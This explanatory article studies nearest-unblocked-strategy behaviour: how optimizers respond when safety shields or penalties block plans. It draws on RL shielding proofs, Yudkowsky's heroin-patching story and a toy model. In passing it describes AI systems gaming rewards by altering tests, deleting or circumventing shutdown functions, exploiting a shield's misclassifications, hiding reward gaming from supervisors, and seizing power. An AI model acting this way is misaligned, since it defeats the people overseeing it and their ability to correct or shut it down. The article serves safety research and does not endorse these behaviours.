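# Nearest-unblocked-strategy behavior: how optimizing agents respond to a fixed safety specification

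## Optimizing agents, safety specifications and shields

Nearest-unblocked-strategy behavior is a pattern that some AI safety researchers expect from optimizers, meaning agents or training processes that search many possible plans and keep the one that scores highest. A safety specification is a written or formal statement of which states or actions the designers forbid. When it rules out the plan that an optimizer would otherwise choose, the optimizer may turn to the closest plan still permitted, which can be as harmful as the first.

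Reinforcement learning is the easiest setting for studying optimizers and prohibitions together, because both the reward and the rules are defined exactly. Researchers have also developed shields, which check each action against the safety specification at run time and block or replace the ones they reject. Shields come with proofs, so researchers can state exactly what a prohibition achieves and what it still allows.

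### Agents that maximize reward

The standard model of an agent acting in the world is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a numerical reward that the agent receives at each step.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a hot-water tank as its running example. The tank holds up to 100 liters, and the controller can open or close its one valve each second. Between 1 and 2 liters flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 liter flows out per second whatever the controller does. The state is roughly the water level plus how long the valve has been in its present position, the actions are "open" and "close", and the transition probabilities describe how the level changes.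 The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way the controller has to discover, and the reward is higher when the heater uses less energy.

A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries actions, observes the resulting state and reward, and adjusts its policy. Because it starts without knowing the transition probabilities, it has to experiment, and it may do dangerous things along the way.

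Only the reward steers this search, so the search does not favor one policy over another because of a difference the reward does not register. In practice the reward is a proxy objective, a score that only approximates what the designers want, and a policy can score well without achieving what they want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behavior that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many people call this "reward hacking" when the score is a training reward. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models raised their scores on some programming tasks by altering the tests or the scoring code. The "specification" in "specification gaming" is the objective, whereas a safety specification lists what the agent must not do while it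 pursues that objective.

### How to construct a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before the agent starts learning. For the water tank the construction goes like this.

1. **Write the safety specification as an automaton.** The tank must never run dry, it must never overflow, and whenever the valve opens or closes it must stay that way for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The researchers write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and translate them into an automaton: a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. Each second the automaton reads the valve action and a coarse label for the water level (below 1 liter, 1 to 99, above 99). It moves to an error state as soon as a run breaks a rule.

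2. **Write an environment model.** This is a simplified description of how the world responds to actions; formal papers call it an "abstraction". For the tank it contains the ranges of inflow and outflow and nothing about the heater, since the heater has no bearing on overflow. It can be crude, but it has to cover everything that the real tank might do.

3. **Combine the two into a game.** Each position in the game pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the environment model, which for the tank gives 602 positions. There are two players. "The environment" picks the next observation, which can be anything the model allows, and "the system" picks the valve action. The system loses if play ever reaches the error state.

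4. **Find the positions from which the system can always stay safe.** The set of these is the winning region. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that shares two authors with the 2017 paper, describe the calculation. Start with the error positions. Add every position from which, whatever the system does, the environment has some reply that leads into the set. Repeat until the set stops growing. Whatever remains outside it is the winning region.

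5. **Turn the winning region into a filter.** In position $g$, after observation $l$, the shield allows exactly the actions whose next position lies in the winning region $W$: $\{a \mid \delta(g, l, a) \in W\}$, where $\delta$ is the function that gives the next position.

The resulting shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, and at low levels it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Both limits come from looking ahead and do not appear in the specification. An opened valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 liters may flow in and none out, so opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100. A closed valve must likewise stay closed for three seconds, so closing it at 3 liters could drain the tank, while closing it at 4 leaves at least 1 liter.

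The game treats the environment as an opponent, so an unlikely sequence of bad events counts as much as a likely one. This makes the shield cautious, but Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it disables an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would carry a real chance of a violation that nothing could later prevent. They call this minimal interference. A controller that never tries a dangerous action would behave exactly as if the shield were absent.

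### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield (called a "pre-shield" in recent papers) gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or "post-shield", checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe one.

Pre-shields and post-shields both keep the agent inside the winning region, and the choice between them is mostly practical. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as input. A post-shield works with any agent, including one that is already trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

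With a post-shield, someone also has to decide which safe action to substitute. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) leaves this choice to the user and lists options such as a fixed action like braking, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. Könighofer and colleagues suggest an action similar to the one the agent chose, since this disturbs learning less. Under either of the last two rules, the shield itself picks a near substitute for the blocked action, before the agent has adapted.

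### Blocking an action versus penalizing it

The common alternative is to leave every action available and subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent does something forbidden. This is easier because it requires no environment model. But an agent that maximizes its total reward will still take the forbidden route whenever the extra reward from doing so exceeds the penalty.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of four states. In the simplest version, one action leads from the start to an unsafe state in one step, and the other leads to the goal in two. Each step carries a penalty of 1. If entering the unsafe state also carries a penalty of 1, the unsafe route totals −1 and the safe route −2, so the optimal policy always enters the unsafe state. The safe route is optimal only when the penalty for entering the unsafe state is greater than 2.

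They also derive how large the penalty must be in general. Write $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ for the lowest and highest reward per step, $D$ for the longest time that any policy takes on average to end an episode, and $C$ for a measure, between 0 and 1, of how much the agent's choices affect whether the episode ends safely. The reward for entering an unsafe state must then lie below

$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

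In the chain, $D = 2$, $C = 1$ and rewards run from −1 to 0, which gives −2, as above.

So penalties can work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) contains a similar result: if rewards have known bounds, a large enough penalty for entering unsafe states makes every optimal policy avoid them. For a perfect optimizer in a fully understood environment, a sufficient penalty therefore has much the same effect as a block. But the designer needs to know how much the agent could gain, and for how long, and the results concern optimal policies, not agents that are still learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent without a shield was generally less safe than the shielded ones in its experiments, despite a strong penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues find that raising the penalty far beyond what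 seems necessary slows learning, and *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training agents under constraints, notes that large penalties can make training noisier and the agent too conservative.

There are also problems for which no penalty of the usual kind gives the right answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties, offer a small example. Minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ somewhere between 0 and 1. The answer is the point where $\sin x$ equals $\varepsilon$. Now drop the constraint and minimize $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead. For any $c$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which ignores the constraint completely. For any $c$ above 1 it is at 0, which gives up all of the benefit. At $c = 1$ these two extremes tie, and no value of $c$ produces the right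 point. (The example concerns a fixed weight on the constrained quantity. The paper exempts classical methods that penalize only the amount of violation.)

With a block, the size of the gain does not matter. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the constrained problem as

$$\pi^\star = \arg\max_{\pi \in \widehat{\Pi}} V(\pi),$$

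where $V(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $\widehat{\Pi}$ contains only the policies that satisfy the safety constraint. A policy outside $\widehat{\Pi}$ is not a candidate, however well it scores. The maximization itself is unchanged, though. The block shrinks the set of candidates, and the agent still takes the highest-scoring member of what is left.

### What the guarantee covers

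Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the environment's behavior is consistent with the environment model, every run of the agent, shield and environment together satisfies the safety specification. Play starts in the winning region, and the shield passes only actions that keep it there. Every position in the region has at least one such action, so the shield never runs out of options. Once the environment does something the model excludes, the construction no longer guarantees anything.

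This argument does not depend on the agent's policy, so it holds however capable the agent is. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. A shield transforms any policy into another policy, and it has "strong safety" if every transformed policy is safe within the assumed model. Such a shield makes a random controller, a badly trained one and one that has learned to aim for an overflow all safe in that model.

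This holds for shields that rule violations out completely. Many real systems can't meet that standard, so designers tolerate a small risk, and the common constructions then lose the property. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, action B carries a 10% chance of disaster, action A carries none, and the specification allows at most a 10% chance of disaster within four steps. A typical probabilistic shield allows any action after which the agent could still meet the specification by playing safe from then on. It therefore allows B at each of the four steps. An agent that takes B every time has a risk of about 34% ($1 - 0.9^4$), even though the environment model is entirely correct.

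Heck and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable. If a specification tolerates some risk, no shield can make every policy safe while leaving every safe policy unchanged, because a shield observes only the current run, while a policy's risk also depends on what it would have done in all the other runs. They do construct shields that keep strong safety, but these block some policies that were already safe.

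An absolute shield guarantees safety only if certain conditions hold. The first is that its environment model is right about whatever matters for safety. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) makes this a formal requirement on the environment and offers no guarantee without it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing shields need the safety-relevant transition dynamics in advance, which is awkward because reinforcement learning agents usually start without them.

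The shield also needs accurate information about the current state. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the environment model, and any mistake in that function carries over into the shield's decisions. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a drone out of every state labeled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified the objects around the drone correctly.

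The proof also assumes that every action that affects safety passes through the shield. If the tank had a second inlet that the controller could open directly, the 93-liter rule would no longer guarantee safety.

Even with all of this in place, the shield guarantees only that runs meet the specification, not that they do no harm. The tank's specification covers water levels and valve timing, so the shield allows a controller that wastes energy. This is deliberate, because the reward accounts for energy use. But a shield would also allow dangerous behavior that its specification leaves out.

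Greater capability does not help an agent violate the specification within the safety game, because the winning region already accounts for every sequence of actions that any agent could try. A fixed shield is one whose specification and environment model stay the same while the agent changes. A more capable agent could be more dangerous behind such a shield only if it were better at reaching situations that the model gets wrong or the shield misreads, acting through channels that the shield does not control, or finding harmful plans that the specification permits.

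## The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument and its premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, argued around 2015 in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the website Arbital, that a capable agent will tend to find the harmful plans that a specification permits. Suppose an agent's decision rule ranks plan $X$ highest. The designers dislike $X$ and add a penalty that they think covers $X$ and everything like it. The agent may then choose $X'$, the plan that most resembles $X$ without triggering the penalty.

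A patch is a new prohibition that designers add after seeing an unwanted behavior. Yudkowsky predicts that after each patch, the agent will find another unwanted plan that the patch narrowly fails to prohibit.

### The happiness example

Yudkowsky imagines programmers who give an AI system the goal of producing human happiness, defined over the states of human brains. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power. It now understands the world better, and its policy space, the set of policies it can conceive of and carry out, grows to include giving people heroin. Heroin scores higher than jokes on the system's measure of happiness, so the system starts planning to administer it.

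The programmers notice the plan before anything happens. They edit the system's utility function (the score it maximizes) to subtract 100 points for any event that counts as the AI administering heroin to humans.

| What the system plans next | What the programmers penalize in response |
|---|---|
| Give people cocaine | Marijuana, cocaine and the other drugs on the current list of prohibited substances |
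| Research a new happiness drug that is not on the list | The AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Any machine forcibly administering heroin |
| Pay humans to administer heroin | Anyone, human or AI, administering happiness-producing drugs to unwilling people, with an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| Run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily | AIs persuading humans to use drugs |

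After the last patch, the system goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. It grows more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. Then it finds that it can alter human brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies.

Each patch generalizes the plan the programmers have just seen, first from one drug to a list, then from the list to a category, then to other agents, then to voluntary use. Each new plan differs from the last in a way that nobody had yet generalized. Yudkowsky grants, for the sake of argument, that the programmers can see the system's plans in advance, that it does not deceive them, and that they can edit it until the end. He adds that the outcome might not be fatal if all of this held indefinitely, but that nobody should want to rely on that.

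He also states the pattern in symbols. In round $i$ the system has utility function $U_i$ and settles on the attainable optimum $X_i$, which the programmers dislike. They add a penalty term $P_i$, which is negative for the plans it covers and zero for the rest. If $\Pi_i$ stands for the policy space in that round, then

$$X_i = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_i} U_i(\pi), \qquad U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i,$$

$$X_i^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_i} U_{i+1}(\pi), \qquad X_{i+1} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{i+1}} U_{i+1}(\pi).$$

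$X_i^{*}$ is what the system does right after the patch, and it looks acceptable. $X_{i+1}$ is what it does once its policy space has widened. The utility function is the same in both cases, and only the set of available policies differs. Since $X_i^{*}$ was already the best of the old policies, any policy that beats it must be one the system could not have found or carried out when the programmers tested the patch, so no test at that time could have revealed it.

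The separate machine, the paid humans and the advertising campaign, however, each follow directly after a patch, with no gain in capability in between. These strategies were available all along, and testing the patched system would have caught them. The brain alteration is more worrying because it appears only after a long period of good behavior.

### What "nearest" means

The agent searches for the plan with the highest score. Closeness to the forbidden plan is a prediction about where that search will end, not a goal of the agent. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, reasons that the agent was attempting the forbidden behavior in the first place, so that behavior probably scored highly, and behaviors close to it probably do too. The nearest unblocked strategy is therefore the permitted plan that shares the most of what made the forbidden plan score highly, though it may share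 none of its wording or appearance.

Armstrong illustrates the problem with a cleaning robot that rushes through its job and knocks over a white vase. The designers add a patch: don't break any white vases. On its next run the robot breaks a blue vase, so they forbid that as well, and then red vases, and mauve-turquoise ones. All of these patches concern color, which had no bearing on the robot's score. Presumably it scored well by finishing quickly, and a robot in a hurry breaks vases of every color. It could slow down beside white vases only, comply fully with the first patch, and lose almost nothing. (Armstrong's own proposal is that the robot should learn from several such patches what they are meant to prevent.)

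The happiness example contains a more extreme case. The plan to make brains produce their own opiates shares no important word with "administer heroin", but the two plans are close because the score depends on brain states and both lead to similar ones. Handing out syringes of salt water would look almost exactly like the forbidden plan but score nothing.

The nearest unblocked strategy is harmful only if the harm comes from the same feature of the plan as the score. A delivery robot might cut across a flower bed because that is the shortest route. If its designers forbid this, the nearest unblocked strategy is to go along the edge of the bed, which takes a few seconds longer and damages nothing. With heroin, the effect on the brain raises the score and is also what people object to, so a plan that keeps most of the score also keeps most of the harm. Prohibitions like the flower-bed one are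 common, and a single patch can be enough for them.

### The three preconditions

Yudkowsky lists three conditions under which he expects the pattern to recur. The agent must choose plans by their consequences, or run some other search that can find a similar plan when its first choice is blocked. The domain must be too complicated for the designers to be certain they have described all the relevant neighbors. The agent must also lack an exact definition of what the designers value in that domain.

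The argument assumes a search over plans or policies, since a substitute for the blocked strategy has to be found somehow. A hand-written controller that opens the water tank's valve at 20 liters and closes it at 80 has only one plan, and if a shield blocks part of it, the controller does not look for another. Search during training also meets this condition. A trained policy may do no planning when it runs, but the training process that produced it searched through many policies and kept what scored well. This is why the reinforcement learning agents of the previous section meet the condition.

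Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned in a comment on Arbital whether the condition would hold for the systems people actually build. He thought a design of the form "maximize this, minus some improvised penalties" looked so hopeless that reasonable developers would not pursue it, and he took the argument as a reason to avoid explicit objectives altogether. Yudkowsky replied that they might really disagree about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a large space of options. Christiano had been considering agents that take actions their overseers would approve of, but Yudkowsky expected that these too would turn out to maximize something once someone worked out the design in detail.

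Yudkowsky uses tic-tac-toe as an example of a domain where a prohibition can be complete. Suppose an agent's utility function penalizes playing in the center. The board has only nine squares, so the designers can check that no other square behaves almost like the center while falling outside their definition of "center". The agent will still choose its best remaining square, but the designers know in advance which squares remain and what each is worth.

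The entry *rich domain* defines the opposite case. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if people cannot search through all of its best strategies and its known mechanics do not let them easily rule out particular outcomes. The entry arranges examples on a spectrum from tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, through chess and Go, to tic-tac-toe played in the real world, where players can do more than mark squares. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* makes the same point about chess, which a player could also win by annoying the opponent, bribing the referee, or switching the pieces while nobody is looking.

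A shield's safety game is a narrow domain that the designers built. The proof about the water tank's 602 positions works because a computer can check them all. The physical tank and the people who depend on it are in a richer domain.

**The definition of value.** Chess also separates the size of a domain from the difficulty of saying what counts as success. Nobody can list all the good moves, since there are far too many positions. But the rules define checkmate exactly, so a chess program can search for it without anyone having to issue patch after patch about which board states are good. If the designers can state exactly what they want, the agent's cleverness works in their favor. (This holds for chess as a logical game. An agent that could also move the physical pieces by stealth could reach a "won" position that no one would accept as a win.)

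Yudkowsky adds a qualification about weak players. An early chess program might keep throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons, and if the programmers forbade that, it might throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reasons. The goal is exact and the fault is in the program's play, so a better search would remove the problem, whereas in the happiness example it makes the problem worse.

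Yudkowsky doubts that people can state exactly what they value in the real world. The set of molecules that "poisonous" covers has a very complicated shape, and "low-value" covers something more complicated still. If designers could give an agent the complete concept, they could tell it to pursue happiness except in low-value ways, without listing forbidden drugs. If they cannot, a few labeled examples of bad plans are unlikely to capture every way a plan can go wrong. Either way, the agent's safety would not come from the patches. He would therefore rather have agents work within categories of actively permitted plans.

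The weak point in this reasoning is the step from "complicated" to "unlikely to be learned". Machine learning systems do learn complicated concepts from examples, and language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing that uses words like "poisonous" and "honest". The question is how accurate a learned concept has to be when an optimizer is searching for plans that satisfy it.

Some other problems recur because the system has goals at all. Arbital's companion article *Patch resistance* describes a system that its designers want to be able to shut down. They write a shutdown function, and the system deletes it because it can achieve its goals better if it keeps running. They penalize deleting or obstructing the function, so the system writes another one that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalize that too, and it builds a separate agent that carries on its work while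 it is off. Continuing to operate is useful for almost any goal, so researchers call it a convergent instrumental strategy. Replacing happiness with some other goal would therefore not remove the pressure toward these neighbors.

### From penalties to blocks

The happiness example uses penalty terms to discourage bad plans, while a shield blocks them, but the method makes little difference to the argument. Yudkowsky's definition covers any attempt to exclude a class of bad behaviors. If a shield removes the set $F$ of forbidden plans, or a large enough penalty deters the agent from them, the agent chooses the best plan outside $F$. Whether that plan is harmful depends on which plans $F$ includes.

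If a heroin plan scored 150 points higher than any alternative and the penalty were 100 points, the agent would choose the plan and accept the penalty. Blocking the plan prevents this but doesn't rule out similar plans.

A penalty in the agent's utility function and a shield also differ in who judges whether a plan is forbidden. The agent applies the penalty to events as it predicts them. If it considers labeling the heroin as medicine, it still predicts that it will administer heroin, so the plan still loses 100 points. A shield judges by its own environment model and the information it receives about the current state. If the label makes the shield misclassify the drug, the plan goes through and keeps its full value, so the agent can gain from the shield's errors. Most reinforcement learning systems compute penalties with code outside the agent, and such penalties have the same weakness.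 *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of optimizers exploiting flaws in simulators and reward functions, concludes that a more capable optimizer will treat guardrails as one more part of its environment to master. This is an extrapolation from anecdotes, though, and an agent can only exploit an error that it has some way to discover.

A fixed shield is also never patched, so the happiness story reduces to its final step, in which the rule stays the same and the policy space grows. In round $i$, the agent chooses the best plan in $\Pi_i$ that lies outside $F$. This is consistent with the proofs in the previous section, because the agent never enters $F$. Its best permitted plan may still change each time $\Pi_i$ grows.

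### Rules that a network has learned

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, extend the argument from written prohibitions, like those in the examples so far, to prohibitions that a neural network learns in training. They consider a network trained first on large amounts of data and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model of human judgments supplies the reward. They expect such networks increasingly to plan toward internally represented goals, meaning that the networks consistently select behavior by predicting whether it will lead to some favored set of outcomes. They leave open to what extent existing networks do this.

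A network could learn some goals that its developers want and some that they don't. Ngo and colleagues think the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem makes it less likely that the good goals would prevent serious misbehavior driven by the others. They give the example of a policy that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from the human one, and it can think of a wide range of ways to make money, then some of those ways will probably be honest by its standard and dishonest by ours. For example, if its concept rules out false statements but doesn't fully cover misleading selections of true ones, it could count a misleading sales pitch as honest because every statement in it is true.

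The learned concept of honesty serves as the safety specification here. It is harder to examine than a written one, because nobody can read it and look for omissions. It is also weaker than a block, since a strong enough wish for money could outweigh it.

Ngo and colleagues describe a similar process in training. When supervisors catch a policy gaming its reward, they penalize it, and the penalties teach it which useful but unwanted behaviors go unnoticed. The effective boundary is then whatever the supervisors can detect. If the policy later seems to behave well, they will find it hard to tell whether it has improved or now games its reward less noticeably.

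In the position paper *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem is real for systems that pursue long-term outcomes while also following rules about their own actions, but he doubts that a rule must match human judgment exactly. His main concern is AI systems that might try to seize power. He argues that the classic version of the worry assumes such a system could do so very easily, and by so many routes that it could get around any particular inhibition. If people restrict its options, few routes may remain, and its aversion to them, together with its aversion to failure, may outweigh what it would gain. He also compares learned motivations to image classifiers, which make odd mistakes on some inputs but are still reliable enough to use. These are arguments rather than experimental results.

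The comparison holds best when nobody is selecting the inputs. Most photographs were not taken to fool a classifier, so its average accuracy is a reasonable guide to how it will perform. An optimizer selects plans for their score, so if bending the rule raises the score, the selected plans will include more of the classifier's mistakes than a random sample would. The size of the increase depends on how many plans the optimizer can consider and how many of the mistakes would raise its score. Carlsmith and Ngo et al. differ mainly in what they expect of these quantities. Carlsmith has in mind systems of intermediate capability with restricted options, while Ngo et al. have in mind systems whose abilities extend to an ever wider range of situations.

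### The comparison with the law

Arbital offers one kind of evidence from outside AI. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses that expect no penalty for obeying the letter of the law often switch to a practice that barely complies. Yudkowsky concedes that law-abiding humans are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, and he gives no specific examples.

Drug regulation supplies some examples that closely resemble the middle of the happiness story. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, a study of deaths in the UK, reports that when governments banned synthetic drugs one at a time, producers rapidly adjusted their products or developed new ones with core structures that the laws did not yet cover. *Acute Intoxications Involving α-Pyrrolidinobutiophenone (α-PBP)*, a Swedish study of poisonings, likewise reports that new structural variants usually replace a drug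 once it is controlled. This supports the claim about what "nearest" means, because the molecule changes while the product still serves the buyers who made the old one profitable. It also shows that the pattern can arise without a single calculating agent, as many producers try different products and the ones that sell stay on the market.

But substitution is not automatic. The UK banned the stimulant mephedrone in April 2010. *Mephedrone, “Bubble” and unidentified white powders* reports a survey of 207 adults in Lancashire town and city centers that November, which found that no clear substitute had emerged. One in 20 respondents had taken mephedrone in the past month, so some users had ignored the ban. Because an agent behind a working shield cannot do the same, the case is a weak test of the argument in either direction.

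Broader rules also seem to have slowed the process, which suggests that a well-chosen category can make evasion rarer without ending it. In 2016 Germany began to ban synthetic drugs by shared structural features instead of one by one. *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* reports that variants with unusual chemical "tails" then appeared, as the argument predicts. But it also reports that the number of substances new to Europe's monitoring agency had fallen, to 46 in 2020, and that legal changes were believed to be the main reason, though other factors may have contributed. The Swedish study gives about 100 a year for 2014 and 2015.

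People also differ from the agents in Yudkowsky's argument in ways that make them more likely to get around rules in some respects and less likely in others. Drug producers understand what the law is for and set out to defeat it, whereas the happiness system has no aim of evading anything. But conscience and fear of prison restrain people, and a chemist can try only so many compounds. In these cases, legislators also kept rewriting the rules for producers of roughly constant ability, while a fixed shield stays the same as the agent improves.

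## When the best permitted option is a harmful one

When a block works, an agent takes the highest-scoring plan that remains. That plan is harmful if the best remaining harmful plan scores higher than the best remaining harmless one. A small calculation shows how this comparison changes as the agent searches more plans.

### The gap

Let $\Pi$ be the set of plans that the agent can find and carry out, and let $s(\pi)$ be the score of plan $\pi$ under the proxy objective. Let $D$ be the harmful plans and $B$ the blocked ones (the set written $F$ in the previous section). The gap is $D \setminus B$, the plans that are harmful but permitted. The optimizer takes the best plan outside $B$, so, ties aside, it ends up in the gap exactly when

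$$\max_{\pi \in D \setminus B} s(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi \setminus (D \cup B)} s(\pi).$$

The system chooses a harmful plan when the best harmful plan that the rule misses scores higher than the best safe plan that the rule permits. Suppose a system built to maximize happiness gives heroin a score of 150, an unlisted drug 140, and telling jokes 20. Once the designers block heroin, the system uses the unlisted drug. If a harmless plan scored 145, the system would choose that instead, and the loophole would still exist but do no damage.

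So designers can shrink the gap or give the agent better safe options. But a stricter rule can make things worse by blocking too much. If a broad rule forbids the harmless plan at 145 but still misses the unlisted drug at 140, the drug becomes the best permitted plan again.

The size of the gap doesn't appear in the inequality. One harmful plan in the gap is enough to cause harm if it has the highest score, and a large gap does no harm if all its plans score low. Size matters only because a larger gap is more likely to contain a high-scoring plan.

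### Why the optimum lies on the edge of the rule

A rule is binding if the agent would have chosen a forbidden plan without it. When plans can vary continuously, a binding rule usually leads the agent to choose a plan at the edge of what the rule permits. If the best permitted plan were strictly inside the permitted region, it would have to be a local peak in the score, because the rule would also permit small changes in every direction and none of them would raise the score. If the score has no peak inside the region, for example because going faster always earns more, the best permitted plan must lie on the edge.

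If the rule is $c(x) \le 0$, the optimum $x^*$ normally satisfies $c(x^*) = 0$ and $\nabla s(x^*) = \lambda \nabla c(x^*)$ with $\lambda \ge 0$. Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which the agent's score $s$ would rise if the designers relaxed the limit.

But $c(x) = 0$ is only the boundary of the written rule. The designers may not know the boundary of the region that is actually safe, say $h(x) = 0$. When the agent chooses a point on the written boundary, it loses some performance if that point is inside the safe region, and it is in the gap, where actions are permitted but unsafe, if that point is outside.

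Suppose the designers of a hypothetical warehouse robot limit its load to 50 kg and its speed to 2 m/s, judging each limit reasonable by itself, but a collision injures people when the load's momentum exceeds 80 kg·m/s. The robot is scored on the goods it moves per minute, which is proportional to load times speed, so it carries 50 kg at 2 m/s, for a momentum of 100 kg·m/s. Only about 2% of the permitted combinations of load and speed exceed 80 kg·m/s, so a controller that picked its settings at random would rarely be dangerous, but the optimizer picks a dangerous setting every time.

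This happens because the score and the harm both grow with momentum. If the danger came from light loads at low speed, the same optimizer would stay far from it. Shields like those Alshiekh and colleagues construct permit everything up to the written limit, because minimal interference requires it, so they add no safety margin.

### How a rare kind of plan comes to win

The following model is invented for illustration. An optimizer draws $n$ plans independently and keeps the highest-scoring one. A fraction $g$ of the plans, the gap share, lies in the gap. The others are safe, except for blocked plans, which are few enough to ignore.

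The scores of safe plans follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so a safe plan scores above $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. About 37% score above 1, 5% above 3, and 1 in 22,000 above 10. The scores of gap plans are also exponentially distributed, but with mean $a$, so a gap plan scores above $x$ with probability $e^{-x/a}$.

Among $n$ safe plans, the expected number that score above $x$ is $n e^{-x}$. This equals 1 at $x = \ln n$, so the best safe score is about $\ln n$. There are about $ng$ gap plans, and the expected number above $x$ is $n g\, e^{-x/a}$, which equals 1 at $x = a \ln(ng)$. The gap therefore tends to win when $a \ln(ng) > \ln n$. Writing $\ln(ng)$ as $\ln n - \ln(1/g)$ and collecting terms gives $(a-1)\ln n > a \ln(1/g)$, so for $a > 1$

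$$n > g^{-a/(a-1)}.$$

| Mean score of gap plans, $a$ | Gap share, $g$ | Number of plans at which the gap overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | $10^6$ |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | $10^8$ |
| 1.25 | 1 in 1,000 | $10^{15}$ |
| 1 | any | never |

This is slightly rough, because the average best score of $m$ draws is about $\ln m + 0.58$, not $\ln m$. Including the constant lowers the threshold by a factor of about 1.8 for any $a$.

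The takeover is also gradual. For small $g$, the chance that the best plan lies in the gap is approximately

$$\int_0^\infty \exp\left(-u - g^{-a} n^{1-a} u^a\right) du.$$

With $a = 2$ and $g$ at 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| Plans searched | Chance of ending in the gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 24% |
| 1 million | 55% |
| 10 million | 87% |
| 100 million | 98% |

If $a = 1$, gap plans and safe plans have the same distribution of scores. Each of the $n$ plans is equally likely to be the best, so the chance of ending in the gap stays at $g$ however many plans the agent searches. If $a$ is below 1, more search makes the agent safer. With $a = 0.5$ and the same gap share, a search over 1,000 plans ends in the gap about two times in a million.

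The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument gives some reason to expect $a > 1$ in the cases that worry people. Designers tend to write a prohibition because the optimizer's preferred plan was harmful, which suggests that harm and score have a common source in those cases. The specific numbers are not forecasts, though. Nobody has established $a$ or $g$ for a real shield, and lowering $a$ from 2 to 1.25 raises the threshold from a million plans to a million billion.

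### What the independence assumption hides

Real optimizers usually start from a plan that works and try variations on it rather than drawing each plan independently, so the scores of the plans they consider are correlated.

Gap plans tend to come in families, which can either delay the takeover or bring it forward. A thousand plans that all rely on editing the same test file have similar scores, so they count as closer to one draw than a thousand. The best gap plan will then probably score less than $a \ln(ng)$, which delays the takeover. But once an optimizer has found one plan in a family, it can improve it step by step and reach the family's best plan after relatively few tries, which can make the takeover happen sooner. Whether it finds the family at all depends on whether some path of rising scores leads there. The value of $n$ is therefore the number of random draws that would do as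 well as the actual search, which could be far larger or smaller than the number of training steps.

The shape of the score distribution matters too. Suppose every gap plan gets a fixed bonus of 1 instead of a higher mean. If scores are exponentially distributed, this multiplies the odds of ending in the gap by about 2.7, and further search doesn't raise them. If scores are normally distributed, the upper tail thins out faster, so with a bonus of one standard deviation, enough search makes the agent almost certain to end in the gap. If 1 in 1,000 plans is in the gap, ending there becomes more likely than not after several trillion plans.

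Many real scores also have a maximum, such as passing every test. Once a safe plan reaches it, a gap plan can only tie. The model also keeps $g$ fixed as $n$ grows, but a more capable agent can think of new kinds of plan, and the harmful share of these may be higher or lower.

### Goodhart's law

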